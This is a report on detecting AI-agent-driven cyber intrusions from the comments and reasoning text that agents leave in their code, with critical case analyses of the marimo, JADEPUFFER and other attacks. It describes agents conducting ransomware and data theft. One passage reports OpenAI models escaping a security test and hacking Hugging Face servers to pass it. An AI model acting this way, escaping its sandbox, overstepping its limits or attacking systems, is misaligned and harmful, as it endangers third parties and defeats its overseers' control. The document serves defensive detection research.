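# Detecting AI-driven intrusions from the comments and reasoning text that agents leave in their code

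## What text do AI agents leave in the code they run, and who can see it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and attackers have begun to use them to break into computers. An attacking agent's commands and scripts often contain text that the target machine doesn't need, such as comments, long descriptive names, status messages, and occasionally fragments of planning. Investigators of intrusions reported in 2026, including one known as JADEPUFFER, have begun to use this text as evidence.

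The comments and reasoning text that agents leave in their code are in plain English, so anyone can read them, but this also makes them easy to overinterpret. Their usefulness for detection depends first on how they reach the target machine.

### From the model to the target machine

A language model by itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as one to run a command in the shell (the program that accepts typed commands). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, lists the tools it may use and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls.

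Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a harmless request through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user wants an architecture diagram added to README.md, the text file that introduces a software project. The harness sends the model the request, its standing instructions and the list of tools. The model returns reasoning, which has a short readable summary and an encrypted body. It also returns a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the user instead of calling another tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls first.

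Codex in this example works on the user's own machine. In an intrusion, the harness usually runs on a computer that the attacker controls, and the file is on a remote machine. The target receives little more than the thirteen characters of `cat README.md`, while the request, the instructions and the reasoning stay with the harness. A defender who saw only that command could not tell whether an agent or a human administrator had sent it. Anthropic's service has the same separation by design. The harness sends a tool name and an input to the place where commands run, gets text back, and keeps the session log elsewhere.

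Suppose, though, that the model's next step is a short script:

```python
from pathlib import Path
# README.md has no diagram yet, so list the components first
component_folders = [p.name for p in Path("src").iterdir() if p.is_dir()]
print(f"Found {len(component_folders)} components to draw")
```

The comment on the second line reads much like the reasoning that was not sent, but the model wrote the comment inside the tool call. An ordinary harness forwards the tool call's input unchanged, including any prose in it. Security researchers call the code or command that an attacker causes a target machine to run a payload.

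Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that a defender normally sees only telemetry, the records of activity on its own systems. These records cover the network requests that arrive and, if the attacker gets far enough to execute code, the commands that run. The defender can't see the agent's messages, internal state or tool calls. This is true even with a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers and reveal how they work. A honeypot's owner can choose what the agent finds there and record everything it does on the decoy, but can't record what it does elsewhere. Occasionally an attacker reveals more by mistake. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team read session logs that the attacker had left exposed.

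### Text that the machine does not need

The script above would build the same list if the comment were removed and `component_folders` were renamed `x`. *NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to write natural-looking code, explains this by treating source code as two channels. Compilers and interpreters, which translate or run code, use the formal channel. People use the natural channel, which includes elements such as names and comments, to understand the code. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) had made the same distinction between an "algorithmic" and an "explanatory" channel, and *Knowledge as Code* (2026) restates it in terms of two readers, a human who recovers a program's meaning and a machine that executes it.

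Comments are the clearest case because the computer ignores them when it runs the code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments by whether they describe what the code does or explain why. It found that explanations of why made up 18.1% of the comment lines from one model and 40.7% from another, though the two had nearly the same test scores. Text that gives both the action and the motive is self-narration, which interests investigators most because a command alone doesn't show the motive.

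Each variable and function in a program needs a name, but any unique string will work, so descriptive wording is there for readers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code across languages, reports that AI code is usually wordier than human code but that the reverse is true in C. The human-written C in the study came mostly from operating-system code, where programmers already favour descriptive function names. A long name is therefore little evidence of AI authorship without knowing what people normally write in that language.

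The machine has to display printed messages such as "Found 6 components to draw", but they add nothing to the task itself. They are useful in an agent's code because the harness returns the output to the model, which then has a labelled result to work from.

The remaining kind is the leaked planning note, a piece of the model's working reasoning that ends up in its output. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, calls the general fault chain-of-thought leakage and lists its signs: phrases like "let me check", announcements of a preliminary judgment, and leftover markers from the model's thinking mode. The study graded answers to users, so it doesn't give a rate of leakage in code. Leaked notes can also be hard to tell from ordinary comments. Any programmer might write "Check the folder exists", but "Wait, let me check the folder exists" looks like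 a leak.

### Why models write it by default

Human programmers comment for their colleagues. An attacking agent has no colleagues on the target machine, so the habit needs some other explanation.

Agents leave comments partly because of how models produce code. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and everything already written feeds into what follows, so a comment is an input to the code beneath it. Pan and colleagues tested this by placing comments from stronger models in front of weaker models' answers to programming problems. When the comments came from correct solutions, the share of problems the weaker models solved rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

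Comments that a model writes for itself help less than comments from outside. Across the four weaker models, the best instruction to comment recovered only about 24% of the gain from outside comments. Some models still do worse when the instructions forbid comments, and Gemma-4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, lost 14.5 points. But ten of the fourteen models in that test showed no significant change, so a need for comments cannot explain in general why models write them.

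Models vary widely in how much they comment their code. Pan and colleagues tested 88 models on contest problems and found that comments made up more than 20% of output tokens for 45.5% of the models and less than 2% for 10.2%. Comments were 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output and 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's, yet the two solved almost the same share of the problems. None of this was attack code, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to intrusions, but they do show that a script without comments may still come from a capable model.

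Training is the other likely cause. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) trained models on equal numbers of tokens of code with different densities of comments, and found that more comments gave better results. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, the score rose from 16.46 to 23.17 as the share of comments rose from 0% to 38%. Developers who want a capable model therefore have a reason to train it on commented code.

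Some AI developers select training code partly for its comments and clear naming. *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's account of its own coding models, says that the company had another model grade 222,066 code files from 0 to 10, using criteria that included a reasonable amount of comments and consistent naming. ByteDance trained a small scoring model on those grades, ran it over its whole collection of GitHub code and dropped roughly the worst tenth. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Fujii, Tajima and colleagues had a model rewrite the training code to follow Google's style guide, including its use of descriptive variable names. That step alone raised scores on coding tests by more than seven points.

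This evidence explains wordy names better than it explains heavy commenting. Fujii and colleagues also penalised overly verbose comments, and ByteDance used criteria that marked code down for leftover debugging messages. The companies behind the leading closed models publish very little about their training data, so the training explanation is only a reasonable inference for many of the models an attacker might rent.

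Developers' attempts to suppress the habit are better evidence that it is strong. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* quotes the instruction "default to writing no comments" from an old system prompt (the standing instructions a harness gives the model) for Claude Code, its coding agent. The company now considers that rule too blunt. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt published by a third party, also includes an instruction not to use shell commands or code comments to talk to the user, which suggests that models were doing so. nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026) found similar instructions about comments in the prompts of other coding tools. The amount of prose therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and a model may write more of it in an attacker's own harness if the attacker doesn't include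 such instructions.

Some of the text that AI agents leave in code survives into finished software. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, matched thousands of probably AI-generated files with older human-written files from the same projects. The AI files had a higher proportion of comments, while most differences in structure were tiny. Some of the gap in comments could come from how the researchers found the AI files. They searched for comments that credit a tool such as ChatGPT, so every AI file had at least one comment, and developers who leave such credits may comment more in general.

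### Where defenders can read it

Runtime detection means using telemetry to spot hostile activity while code is running, rather than inspecting files before or after. It can use an agent's comments and reasoning text only if a live record contains them, and ordinary records vary widely in how much they keep.

| Record | Text a defender can read | Text that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Script file on disk | Every kind of artifact, in full | Everything, once the attacker deletes the file |
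| Command line of a process | Anything inside the command itself, comments included | The contents of a script that the command only names |
| Script log, such as PowerShell's on Windows | The script's text as the machine runs it, often already decoded | Scripts in other languages; full coverage needs an administrator to switch it on |
| Database query log | Queries with their names and comments | Comments that some client software strips before sending |
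| Honeypot recording | Commands, uploads and requests made to the decoy | Anything the attacker does elsewhere |
| Encoded payload | Everything, if somebody decodes it | Everything, until then |
| Compiled program | Printed messages and sometimes function names | Comments and most variable names |
| Log of process names | "bash" or "python3" | All the artifacts |

The difference between a command line and a process name matters most in practice, because many organisations collect only the name. Windows, for example, leaves the command line out of its process-creation events unless an administrator turns that setting on. Whether a company can read a given script can therefore depend on what it logs.

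For *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) of the security company Sysdig monitored Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI through system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one session, they recorded five rounds of the agent loop in ten seconds. Each round started a fresh shell, ran one command and closed the shell, with a call to the model's provider between rounds. The user saw a single reply, while the monitoring tool logged 64 program launches. Program names were of little help in identifying the agents, since two of the three ran under Bun and Node.js, general-purpose programs for running JavaScript that many other applications use. The command lines were more useful, and one of Sysdig's rules searches them for options that switch off an agent's safety controls.

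Those agents ran on the monitored machine itself. When an attacker works remotely, the calls to the model's provider happen out of the defender's view, and only the commands are visible on the target. But if an intruder runs one of these coding agents on the victim's computer, the agent saves its session data in a predictable folder there. A defender who reaches that folder in time may recover some of the text that would otherwise have stayed on the attacker's side.

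### Four questions that the text might answer

Someone who finds a heavily commented script on a server will have several questions, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

Comments and names in code are evidence of whether an AI wrote it, because they reflect how the author writes. But knowing that an AI wrote the code doesn't establish when it was written. A person can ask a chatbot for a script on Monday and run it unchanged on Friday, with the same comments in it.

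Text that reacts to earlier results can help show whether an agent is choosing the steps live. If a command fails with an unusual error, and seconds later a new script arrives with a comment about that error, something read the result and adjusted. A fast, repeating rhythm of short commands also suggests a live agent, although ordinary automation is fast too. An agent can also work live without leaving any AI-written code, by launching existing tools that people wrote.

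A comment about reading the configuration file to find the database password doesn't show whether the activity is hostile. It could just as easily come from a company's own coding agent making a repair as from an intruder's agent. Hernández and Lo Prete don't try to judge an agent's intent. Their rules look for specific acts, such as reading sensitive files.

When considering which model is behind an intrusion, Pasquini and colleagues treat the model and the harness as separate unknowns, and call the pair the adversary configuration. The distinction matters especially for prose, because a system prompt that discourages comments can make a model that usually writes many of them look like one that writes few.

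### True and false positives

Any automatic method for answering one of these questions will sometimes miss real cases and sometimes wrongly flag others. If a detector for AI-written code flags 90 of 100 scripts that an AI wrote and 5 of 100 that people wrote, its true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) is 90%, and its false positive rate (the share of other cases it wrongly flags) is 5%. Making the detector stricter usually lowers both, so neither rate means much without the other. The rates also apply only to the question they were measured on, so even if a detector catches 90% of AI-written scripts, we don't know what share of hostile scripts it would catch.

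Published accuracy figures often report precision, the share of files a filter keeps that involve AI, rather than the true positive rate, the share of all AI-involved files that the filter keeps. For example, Mao and colleagues checked 100 of the files their filter had kept and found that 88 involved AI. That figure would be lower if AI-involved files were rarer in the collection, even with the same filter.

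## What have investigators found in real intrusions?

Investigators often have to infer that an agent was involved in an intrusion, because they see only what reached the target. Occasionally they can confirm it directly, for example when they have the agent's session logs or when a model's developer acknowledges that its model was responsible. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks with reported or suspected AI use, grades its entries in a similar way. Of the 289 entries up to 17 November 2026, 146 are graded as confirmed, 110 as credible inferences from artifacts such as AI-written code or comments, and 33 as suspected. The totals are a poor measure of intrusions alone, because the list also includes frauds with faked voices and videos. The "confirmed" grade is also looser than direct confirmation, because an investigator's own statement is enough if forensic detail supports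 it.

Two of the most detailed accounts of text that an agent left behind come from Sysdig, and both are inferences.

### The marimo intrusion

Marimo is a programming notebook, a web page in which people write and run Python code. A flaw in older versions lets an outsider open a command line on the server with a single request. On 10 May 2026 an attacker used this flaw on a server where Sysdig was recording the commands. Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, describes the attack in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) as the first agent-driven intrusion the company had captured.

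The attacker ran a first command within about a second of connecting and began collecting passwords and keys half a minute later. About an hour after that, the attacker used stolen credentials to fetch a login key from the victim's Amazon cloud account. The key gave access to a second machine, a gateway to the internal network. Eight short sessions on the gateway took 113 seconds in total, and by the end the attacker had copied the contents of an internal database.

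Clark bases his case for an agent on those 113 seconds. He accepts that speed and simultaneous connections show only automation, but he argues that something was composing the commands during the attack and gives four signs of it.

One is an apparent guess. The attacker asked for six tables from a database that nothing on the gateway identified. The names resemble those used by Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, but one of the six, a table of credentials, does not exist in any released version of Langflow. Clark argues that nobody who had tested a script beforehand would have included it, whereas a model working from a general idea of such databases might. But a crude script meant for many different applications would also ask for tables that some of them lack. And eight seconds before requesting the credentials table, the attacker had asked the database to list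 its tables. Clark doesn't report the answer. If the list came back with those names in it, the attacker was reading and not guessing, and a person could have done that too. (As printed, the listing command has a quoting mistake that would probably have made it fail, which favours Clark.)

The sign that has drawn most attention is a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". It opened a block of commands, written in English, that searched for stored passwords and keys. Clark treats the comment as leaked planning because it reads like someone deciding on a next step rather than describing the code.

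Clark concedes that a person typing at a remote terminal could leave such a comment, but he rules this out because the commands came from six internet addresses at a "sub-second cadence". But he also gives the pace as one block of commands every ten seconds, and the commands he prints with times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person pasting from prepared notes could keep up that pace. The six addresses belonged to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on Cloudflare's network. Clark explains that this kind of relay sends each request out through whichever location Cloudflare picks, so a person using it would also seem to be in several places at once.

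In a later summary of the same attack, Sysdig leaves out the concession and refers to artifacts "that no human attacker would ever write into a script".

The next sign Clark cites is how the commands handled output. They printed dividing lines between results, cut long output to 30 or 40 lines, turned off page-by-page display and bundled six database queries into one request. These choices make sense if the output goes back to a model, which can process only a limited amount of text and needs clear breaks between results. Clark also says that every command discarded its error messages, though the database queries he reproduces did not. He accepts that a well-made human script might have any one of these features, so he relies on finding them together. But a chatbot could also have written a script with these features earlier, so they are better evidence that AI wrote the commands than that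 an agent was running them live.

The remaining sign is that the attacker reused the output of earlier commands. The attacker found a database password in a file and used it in the next query 13 seconds later. The attacker also received a list of secrets from the cloud account and chose which one to fetch 20 seconds later. Clark allows that a script with enough logic could do the same. A quick person could also work at that pace.

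Of the four signs, only the comment is prose, and the other three would remain without it. Together they make a fixed script unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a person entering AI-written commands, because ruling that out depends on the pace of the attack, and Clark is careless with times. He says that the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for 69 minutes. He also says that the stolen credentials were first used four minutes after the theft, but his timeline shows a gap of 62 minutes. An agent is still the most likely explanation, but Clark goes too far in calling the case "clear-cut".

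### JADEPUFFER

The second case had far more text. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a late June 2026 attack that Sysdig believes is the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole operation. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The intrusion began on a server running Langflow, through a known flaw that let anyone run Python code there. The attacker searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, copied Langflow's own database and probed the internal network. The real target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba system that stores settings for other programs. There the attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

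Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct payloads. The payloads were encoded in Base64, which represents any data as ordinary characters, so their comments were readable only after decoding. Clark offers four lines of evidence that a model controlled the intrusion.

#### Code that explains itself

The decoded payloads contained many remarks explaining what each step was for. One comment introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop" (high return on investment), and a printed message gave the reason for deleting another database, which was that it "is largest". Clark argues that models annotate disposable one-line commands this way by default and that people don't.

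This is good evidence that an AI wrote the code. But Clark doesn't say how many of the 600 payloads had such remarks, and several of the comments he prints are labels like "Create new admin user" that any programmer might write. The comments are weaker evidence that an agent carried out the attack, since a person could have run a chatbot's scripts by hand. The remarks about particular databases help a little because they show that the author knew what was on the server. That suggests the author wrote the code during the attack, although whoever supplied the database password might have explored the server earlier.

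The comments were also factually unreliable. In the line that described the databases as high-ROI, the agent also wrote that their data was "already backed up" to another server. Clark found no evidence of any backup, and that server's address appears nowhere else in the attack. Even so, he treated the unverified comment as fact. His list of indicators labels the address as a server for stolen data, and in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* he refers to "the staging server used for the stolen data".

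Similarly, the ransom note claimed AES-256 encryption, but the database function that the attacker used defaults to the weaker AES-128. Text in a payload can show what its author believed, or wanted a reader to believe, but an investigator needs the traffic records to find out whether data left the network.

#### The 31-second correction

Clark considers the handling of failures his most precise evidence. The clearest example is the attacker's attempt to create an administrator account on Nacos.

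| Time since first attempt | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Created the account with a scrambled password |
| 12 seconds | Tried to log in and failed |
| 24 seconds | Tried the default login and prepared a simpler password |
| 43 seconds | Deleted the account and rebuilt it, scrambling the password by a different method |
| 54 seconds | Logged in |

The 31 seconds run from the failed login to the rebuilt account. The payload that fixed the problem was 15 lines long, and Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. He gives other examples of the attacker adapting. When a storage service replied in an unexpected format, the next payload read that format. When Nacos rejected a forged access token because the owner had changed the default key, the attacker dropped that approach. When a link between databases blocked a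 deletion, the next payload turned off the check that had blocked it.

The timing is strong evidence that a model was reading results and choosing the next action. A person pasting errors into a chatbot could produce equally specific repairs, but hardly at 12 and 19 seconds a step. A script that tried a second way of creating an account would also look much like this, but its author would have had to foresee several unrelated failures and prepare the right fix for each. A person could still have been following the session and stepping in only occasionally.

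Even if every comment had been removed from the record, defenders could still have seen a failure and a matching repair 31 seconds later.

#### Planted text and a payment address

The third line of evidence is that the attacker read and understood natural-language text on the target. In sessions weeks apart, it acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Clark calls the text "planted", which suggests that Sysdig had prepared at least part of the first machine as a decoy. An ordinary scanner looks for patterns and would probably have ignored the text, but a person could have read it. Clark does not reveal the text or the response, perhaps so that the trick keeps working, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

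The last item is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation. A model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark says that Sysdig's data can't show which explanation is right. A careless person could also have copied the address from the documentation. It is odd to count the address among four "independent lines of evidence" for a model, since it isn't evidence of one if the operator supplied it, as Clark accepts is possible.

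### The person behind the agent

The security company Expel accepted that a model did much of the work but objected to how people described the case. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at Expel, who points out that Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, while second-hand reports applied it to the agent. Walton believes the model was directed by an unskilled human, who let it encrypt a system without making sure of keeping the key and didn't provide their own payment address.

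In the second criticism, Walton assumes that the address was not the operator's, which Sysdig leaves open. The first criticism may also be overstated. Clark says that the code printed the key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim couldn't recover the data even by paying. But the agent evidently received the output of its other payloads, since it corrected them. If the printed key was returned the same way, it may be in a session log on the attacker's side, even if the operator never saw it.

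The two companies disagree less about the human role than their headlines suggest. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The attacker also logged in to the MySQL server with an administrator's credentials that Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in, while Clark states in the report only that their origin is unknown. So when Sysdig describes the model's part as "end-to-end", the phrase can cover only the steps between the first break-in and the ransom note.

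Sysdig sells runtime detection and recommends it in its reports on these attacks, so it gains if customers believe that agents are attacking them and that monitoring will reveal it. This doesn't make the timestamps wrong, but the full recordings are Sysdig's, and the company chose which payloads to print. Such dependence on one source is common. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 of the 289 entries have only a single independent publisher.

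### ENCFORGE and the thinning of the comments

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July, after Sysdig published its findings. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a new program, ENCFORGE, that encrypts about 180 types of file, including the formats that hold trained AI models and their training data. Clark's strongest reason for identifying the same operator is that the ransom note gave the same contact address as in the first attack, but the address is not evidence of whether an agent was involved.

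Self-narration persisted only in a reduced form. The main script that Clark reproduces has four comments that number and name its steps, such as "Step 4: Verify", and its output messages use abbreviated labels like "cp" and "chk". None of the comments gives a reason for choosing a target, and a human programmer could easily have written them.

ENCFORGE is a compiled program, so it has no comments to read, though its help text survives. Clark presents this text as another case of an agentic attacker documenting its own tools, but command-line programs normally have help text whoever writes them. The text does give some indication of the program's purpose, because its example of extra files to encrypt names two AI model formats. Clark doesn't show that an AI wrote ENCFORGE, and he describes it as a sign of an operator investing in reusable tools.

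The argument for an agent now depends almost entirely on how the attacker adapted. The attacker was inside a container, a sealed-off compartment of the server, and failed to download ENCFORGE into it. Over the next five and a half minutes, the attacker produced seven versions of a script to get the program out of the container and running on the host machine. According to Clark, each version corrected a specific fault in the one before. The time between versions ranged from 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes. That is very fast for someone writing scripts unaided, but a person working with a chatbot could plausibly have managed the slower steps, so the timing is weaker evidence of an agent than it was in June.

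When Clark recalls the evidence that the first attack involved an agent, he lists the comments, the 31-second repair and the response to planted text, but not the Bitcoin address.

### When investigators could read the logs

Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks team, identified an attacker's AI agent directly from exposed logs, so it didn't have to infer the agent's involvement from code comments. Pasquini and colleagues cite this case. The attacker had sent the agent a command through the messaging service Telegram, and the agent responded by starting a file server in the attacker's home directory, which put the attacker's configuration files, target lists, exploit scripts and session logs on the open internet. The records showed that the harness was Hermes Agent, an open-source program, and the model was DeepSeek. IT Brew dates Unit 42's report to 30 July 2026.

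Logs of one session on 7 May show the agent's decisions in its own words. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, found 84 Langflow servers and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that server's settings prevented the attack. The agent noted that it was "stuck" and that the deployments were small, and began looking for a flaw with more potential victims. After comparing ten product families, it chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, partly because the public exploit for it was popular on GitHub.

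The agent had 25,209 n8n servers in China to choose from. It sampled about 100 addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, but every form the agent found required one. The agent wrote "Let me check other targets" and scanned more than 50 others without success, which is where the recovered record ends.

Those notes resemble the marimo comment, but they stayed in the session log. An administrator of one of the n8n servers would have seen little more than requests for its version number and forms, with no sign of their purpose or what sent them. The Unit 42 logs therefore show that agents write this sort of planning text in real attacks, but that targets may never see it.

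The autonomous attacks all failed. According to Unit 42, the same person's successful attacks were manual. The attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and ran commands on 11 marimo notebooks. The marimo attacks used the same flaw as the intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May. Unit 42 doesn't connect the two cases, but its findings are a reason to read Sysdig's with caution, because this Chinese-speaking attacker had a working agent and still broke into marimo servers by hand.

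Unit 42 had direct access to an attacker's machine but couldn't verify that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders where they developed exploits. The attacker had given Codex full access to those folders and turned off storage of its responses, and Unit 42 found no Codex conversations. An agent may still have helped to prepare some of the attacks listed as manual.

According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the research company OpenAnalysis examined a compromised computer on which an attacker had fully installed Claude and Codex. It recovered the prompts, tool-use records and policy-violation notices.

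A developer can also confirm that its models were behind an intrusion. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a security test through an unknown flaw and hacked servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI could identify the models as its own and say what task they had been given, which established both facts more firmly than any commentary in the commands could have.

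### Other cases from the second half of 2026

Most of the later reports say less about text, and the grounds for involving an agent vary.

Jesta Security, an Israeli company, intercepted a five-day attack on its network in July. Aviatrix, in its summary of the case, identifies the attacker as an agent powered by DeepSeek that opened hundreds of short sessions and aimed to take over more than 1,200 machines. Aviatrix treats the Chinese characters in the payloads, along with the agent's rapid behaviour, as a sign of deliberate use by a Chinese attacker. The characters aren't enough to support that conclusion, since a model may write Chinese because its operator does, because the text in front of it is Chinese, or because it learned from a lot of Chinese code.

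SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, confirmed that attackers used AI agents, including one called OpenClaw, against the government. Despite the article's title, the ministry described a hybrid operation that combined agents with conventional hacking. TechRadar criticised the original account, by the security company Dream, for publishing no technical indicators, naming no model and lacking confirmation from the victim. It also found that Dream's summary, which claimed that the attackers had installed backdoors, contradicted the company's detailed account, in which a login requirement blocked one. The ministry's statement provides the missing confirmation, but not the evidence that outsiders would need to judge how much the agents did alone.

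Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours. During negotiations, the attacker volunteered that they had used leading AI models and agent software built for attacks. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and *AI Hacking Incidents* grades cases that rest on an attacker's own claim as only suspected. This case had other evidence too, because the agents passed information to one another in structured text files and the investigators judged some scripts to be AI-generated from the look of their user interfaces. The attacker had also used stolen keys to run AI models on the victim's own cloud account, so the victim would have had access to at least some of the model calls.

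These agents left a lot of prose, including an 80-page audit of the victim's security. The attacker had told the agent to write the audit, so it was meant for a human reader, unlike a stray comment.

DIVD, a Dutch organisation that warns others about security flaws, was itself breached. DIVD CSIRT, its incident response team, lists the case as an attack "involving AI agents". Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that the agent combined two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, a program for handling support requests, and gained full control of the system in seconds. It then stole data and moved on to other services. DIVD's account is enough to establish that the breach happened, but it is weaker evidence of an agent's involvement than a session log would be. The attack's speed doesn't prove an agent was involved either, as Clark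 acknowledged of the marimo attack.

In November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses. According to Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*, both criminals and state-backed attackers have adopted it. The campaigns go back at least to August, and some went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation. Researchers have counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. These panels are on the attacker's side, like the file server that revealed the DeepSeek operator, so they may identify an agent even if it left no comments on the target.

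## How reliably can code be recognised as written by an AI?

Sysdig's case for an agent behind JADEPUFFER began with the style of the code. Several other companies have judged malware to be AI-written on similar grounds, mostly without claiming that an agent was running it. They explain their reasoning in their reports but give no error rates. Academic researchers have measured error rates for software that detects AI-written code, but they tested it on ordinary programs, not attack code.

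### What analysts treat as signs of AI

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this one as a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, on a popular open-source system administration tool. The attacker would still have needed a valid password. The criminals had planned together to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped them.

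The script had many docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers put at the start of functions. Google calls them "educational", meaning that they explain the code as a tutorial would. It also mentions detailed help menus. A lone attacker has little use for either, but several criminals planned this operation together, and people who share a tool often document it.

The most telling clue is a severity score in the script. Security researchers rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS, and Google calls this score hallucinated, meaning that a model made it up. Google doesn't explain how it knows, but nobody had published the flaw, so there was probably no official score to copy. A criminal also gains nothing by rating a flaw in a private script. Published descriptions of flaws usually include a score, so a model imitating them might well add one.

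Google's other clue is the script's "textbook" layout, including a tidy class named `_C` for coloured text. Google considers this layout highly characteristic of models' training data. But people wrote much of that data, so a human programmer with tidy habits could also produce it.

Google concludes from this evidence, with "high confidence", that the attacker used an AI model to help find the flaw and to help with its "weaponization", which means turning it into a working exploit. It doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The clues in the script support the claim about weaponization, but a script's style doesn't show how anyone found the flaw. Google's argument about discovery rests on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule. Ordinary scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and mishandled input,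 while leading models are good at noticing them. Human reviewers can notice them too, which makes Google's confidence about discovery harder to justify.

IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) examines a PowerShell script, which IBM named Slopoly, that a ransomware group left on a victim's server. The script is a backdoor, a program that lets attackers send commands to a machine they have already broken into. IBM lists its extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurate variable names, but good professional programmers produce all of these. IBM also points to an unused function, perhaps left over from repeated rounds of work with a model, and to comments that falsely describe the program as "polymorphic", meaning able to change its own code as it runs.

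A model could easily have written that boast, but human malware authors exaggerate too. IBM also allows that the tool that produced the script may vary the names and settings in each copy, and the comment may have meant only that. IBM calls the script "likely" AI-generated and could not determine which model the group used.

Google found comments marking certain blocks of code as unused in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Google infers that the attackers asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious code, and that the model labelled the filler. The labels are good evidence that a model wrote the filler, because a person adding decoy code to fool an analyst would have good reason not to label it.

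*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in five weeks. In the attacker's code, Amazon's analysts noticed comments that merely restated function names, empty documentation stubs, crude handling of data and more effort on formatting than on function. A careless beginner might leave most of these signs too. The attacker had also stored files on a publicly accessible server, including AI-generated attack plans, which are much stronger evidence of AI use than the comments. Amazon could tell that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers.

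In Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025), another AI made the judgement. Microsoft had blocked a phishing email whose attachment, an image file containing code, hid its purpose behind business vocabulary. The company's analysts suspected AI and asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work, to assess the file. Copilot gave five indicators:

- long descriptive names with random characters on the end, such as `processBusinessMetricsf43e08`
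- a highly modular, over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal business language
- thorough but formulaic methods of hiding the code
- technically correct markup that the attack didn't need

Some of these signs are weak evidence. Ordinary tools for disguising code also add random characters to names, and business language in the comments suited an attachment that posed as a business dashboard. Microsoft doesn't say how often Copilot is right about such files. Copilot's judgement also didn't affect whether Microsoft caught the email, because the filters had relied on signs such as the file type, a known malicious web address and the sender apparently having emailed themselves.

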